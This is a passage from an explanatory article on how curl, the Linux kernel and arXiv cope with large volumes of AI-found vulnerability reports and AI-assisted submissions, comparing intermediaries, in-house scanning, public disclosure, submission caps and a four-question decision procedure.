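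Stenberg thinks the reports were high quality but labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. He says it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if future findings are as trivial. Nearly all the reports were accurate, but an intermediary could still have helped by correcting the severity ratings and sending the reports in smaller batches.

### Running the AI yourself

If vulnerability reports aren't special, as Filippo Valsorda argues, maintainers could also run the AI models themselves. He suggests including them in continuous integration, the automatic checks that many projects run whenever somebody changes the code. Models have become good enough to be useful. Anthropic says that on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, they went from finding under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% this year.

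The main advantage of doing without an intermediary is control. A maintainer can scan one part of the code on a quiet weekend and stop after finding enough to fix. The maintainer can also catch a flaw before releasing it, which avoids having to publish an advisory or keep the flaw secret. curl does both. Its own AI scans led to most of the several hundred fixes it made before the Mythos scan, and AI tools comment on proposed changes alongside human reviewers.

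When a project runs its own tools, somebody still has to sort the results. One company's tool gave curl more than 600 possible issues in a single scan. Outsiders also sent curl more than one report a day even though it ran its own tools, because people with different models and instructions find different flaws.

Some of Valsorda's readers thought he was too quick to give up on outside reporters. Frederik Braun replied that some reports are still special, and that projects should publish threat models so that reporters know what a good one requires. Valsorda agreed that extremely serious reports, and those from highly trusted people, need a separate route. Juho Forsén, who has reported many flaws in Go, wanted projects to put more effort into relationships with individual researchers. Valsorda said this would have been worthwhile with Forsén but might not be worthwhile often enough with others.

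Forsén in effect suggests finding trusted intermediaries one person at a time. This may take too much work for a project that receives reports from hundreds of strangers, but a project that keeps hearing from the same two or three careful people would be foolish to treat their reports like raw model output.

Valsorda also described his claim that anyone can run these models as only partly true at the time, and he expected openly available models to catch up within one to three months. Even then, a maintainer would need money for computing and enough knowledge to judge the results. Valsorda himself belongs to an organisation of professional maintainers whose clients pay them a retainer.

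### Fixing flaws in public

When a flaw is kept secret, fewer people can help fix it, and maintainers have to be careful about where they discuss it. Secrecy is worth these drawbacks only if it keeps the flaw from attackers, which is less likely when an ordinary AI tool can find it.

Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel, proposed in May 2026 that any security bug found by AI should be public. Willy Tarreau (2026) largely agreed in his reply in the email thread *Documentation*. He had seen up to three reports of the same flaw within two days. He wanted an exception for the rare reporter who had used AI skillfully enough to find a bug that others would probably miss.

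The kernel's current rule is close to what Torvalds proposed. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* tells people who found a bug with AI to treat it as public, but to send the reproducer only if a maintainer asks. Public reporting should also reduce duplicates, since reporters can't search a private list. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* explains that maintainers end up directing reporters to fixes from weeks earlier.

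Participants on oss-security, a public mailing list, had a similar argument. Clemens Lang of Red Hat reported that several groups using language models had found the same flaw while it was under embargo, the agreed period of secrecy before publication. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bachmeyer (2026) concluded that projects should refuse embargoes for such flaws, because they can't know who else has found one and kept quiet.

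The objection is that a flaw anyone could find is still safer than one everybody has read about. Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*, compares a flaw that AI can find to a needle in a haystack, and argues that publishing it creates more opportunity for attacks. On oss-security, an account belonging to a company called ROI AI added that public reports put maintainers under time pressure. Bachmeyer suspected that the account was a chatbot promoting a product, but the point is reasonable whoever wrote it.

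Duplicate reports are good evidence that some flaws are easy to find, but they don't show how many, because nobody in either debate gave the share of AI-found flaws that only one person reported. Well-meaning researchers may also greatly outnumber the attackers searching the same code. A cautious project could therefore keep a serious flaw private until a second person reports it. Bachmeyer similarly suggests that a duplicate could be the signal to end an embargo.

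curl's rule depends on how serious a flaw is, not on how someone found it. The difference matters because almost every report to curl now involves AI. Under the kernel's rule, Tong's flaw could have become public on 15 September, 29 days before curl released the fix. The team could have rushed out a release, but it had chosen to take longer so as not to cause further problems.

Stenberg accepts that attackers will have more time to exploit minor flaws under curl's rule. He thinks people are unlikely to post a serious flaw publicly by mistake, because reporters almost never understate a problem. The rule doesn't reduce the work per report, but he hopes outsiders will now share that work. It's too early to tell whether enough of them will, and a less famous project would probably attract fewer helpers.

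### Limiting what people may send

A recipient can also limit how much it accepts. arXiv, a website where researchers post papers that journals usually haven't reviewed yet, has limited each person to two submissions a month since 1 October 2026. In September it received 40,363 papers, about twice as many as two years earlier, along with almost 9,000 support tickets. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

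The limit covers all subjects and counts rejected papers, so nobody can get round it by submitting under another subject or trying again after a rejection. But it doesn't count papers that a co-author submits, as theHigherGeometer (2026) pointed out on Mastodon. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting.

Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer than September, so the daily average rose by only about 1%. One month is too little to judge the author cap by, since nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. If most of the growth comes from people who send one or two papers a month, the cap won't affect it.

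Limits can take little work to run because nobody has to assess each item first, but this also means they turn away good work along with bad. A researcher's excellent third paper has to wait even if a stranger's two weak ones go straight to the moderators. SocArXiv, a similar site for the social sciences, instead limited submissions by topic. Cohen (2026), its director, reports that it turned away papers about AI models for about three months from November 2025, partly to relieve its moderators.

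Charging a fee is another way to limit reports. Stenberg has so far decided against it for curl. He expects international payments and refund requests to create more work, and he doesn't want to discourage people who have found real flaws.

For a software project, the more serious problem with a limit is that turning away a report leaves the flaw in place. An author can post a rejected paper elsewhere, but users can do little about a flaw the maintainers refuse to hear about. For this reason, Valsorda at first thought curl's July pause went too far. He later admitted that he had no argument that answering reports was the best way to protect users.

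curl isn't entirely free to refuse reports either. It issues its own CVE numbers, and before the pause it learned that the rules require it to respond to some critical flaws within 72 hours. Reporters can also appeal if it declines to give a flaw a number. Stenberg recounts one appeal that reached curl in February 2026. MITRE, which handled the dispute, asked the team for essentially the same explanation three times before agreeing with it in June.

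### Why small projects may still need help

Unchecked reports, in-house AI and public handling work best for recipients that already have expertise. curl has a full-time lead developer and an experienced security team, and the Linux kernel has a dedicated security team. A volunteer who maintains a small library alone may never have handled a vulnerability, and could easily spend a weekend on a report that curl's team would dismiss in ten minutes.

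If that volunteer runs a model on the library, they may get a list of 30 possible flaws and have no good way to tell which are real. Posting the list publicly would help if experienced people came to sort it, but otherwise the volunteer would have given attackers the list and still have to fix everything alone.

AI can narrow the gap by helping reporters write fixes. According to the kernel's guidance, many AI tools are better at writing code than at evaluating it, and reporters should send a fix they have tested. A volunteer may find it easier to review a short patch with a test than to assess a long argument about how an attack might work. But the volunteer still has to notice if the patch removes a feature that users need or, like one of OSS Scanner's suggestions to curl, would introduce the vulnerability it is supposed to fix.

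Some small projects don't need an intermediary because their flaws endanger hardly anyone. Under the kernel's guidance, reporters should not take up a maintainer's time with unimportant flaws in old code that has one maintainer and hasn't changed for over a year, because such code probably has almost no users. This reasoning is risky for a library that other software includes, because its maintainer may not know how many people depend on it. Projects with many users and few experts need an intermediary most. For them, a programme like Patch the Planet, which also writes fixes, is a better model than OSS Scanner.

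### A procedure for deciding

A recipient can choose between these options by working through four questions, starting with the ones that rule options out.

1. Does it have to accept every item? A federal court can't cap the number of new cases, and a police unit shouldn't ignore its hundredth abuse tip of the week. If the answer is yes, the recipient can't use limits and has to find another way to reduce the work.
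2. What would happen if an item waited a month? If the answer is "very little", a limit or a pause may be enough. If someone could be hurt, urgent items need a route that stays open even when the recipient pauses everything else.
3. Would secrecy protect anyone? Medical notes and abuse images must always stay private, which rules out public handling and restricts who can act as an intermediary. A serious software flaw should usually stay private until there is a fix, unless others have clearly found it already.
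4. Can the recipient tell real items from false ones, and does it have the hours to do so? If it can, it may be better off with unchecked reports or its own AI. If it can't, it needs an intermediary.

The answers can differ for two kinds of item that reach the same recipient, as they do at curl.

| Recipient and item | Must accept every item? | Harm from a month's delay | Needs secrecy? | Can judge items itself? | Reasonable choice |
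|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| curl, minor flaw | Mostly no | Small | No | Yes | Direct reports, handled in public |
| curl, serious flaw | In practice, yes | Large | Until the fix | Yes | Direct reports, handled privately |
| Widely used library with one volunteer | No | Possibly large | Usually, until the fix | Often not | An intermediary who also writes fixes |
| arXiv, new paper | No | Usually small | No | Yes, but slowly | A limit per person |
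| Clinic, draft note | Yes | Large | Always | Yes, if the clinician has time | The clinician alone, or with a scribe if time is short |
| Police unit, abuse tip | Yes | Large | Always | Yes, but not in such numbers | A clearinghouse that sorts tips first |

The fourth question is the easiest to get wrong, because people tend to underestimate how long checking takes. A software project could ask for ten unchecked reports and record the hours it spends on each, including the fix. If the ten take 40 hours and the maintainer has five hours a week, the maintainer can handle about one report a week. The maintainer then shouldn't sign up for a service that might send 45 in a single email unless someone else will hold the rest.
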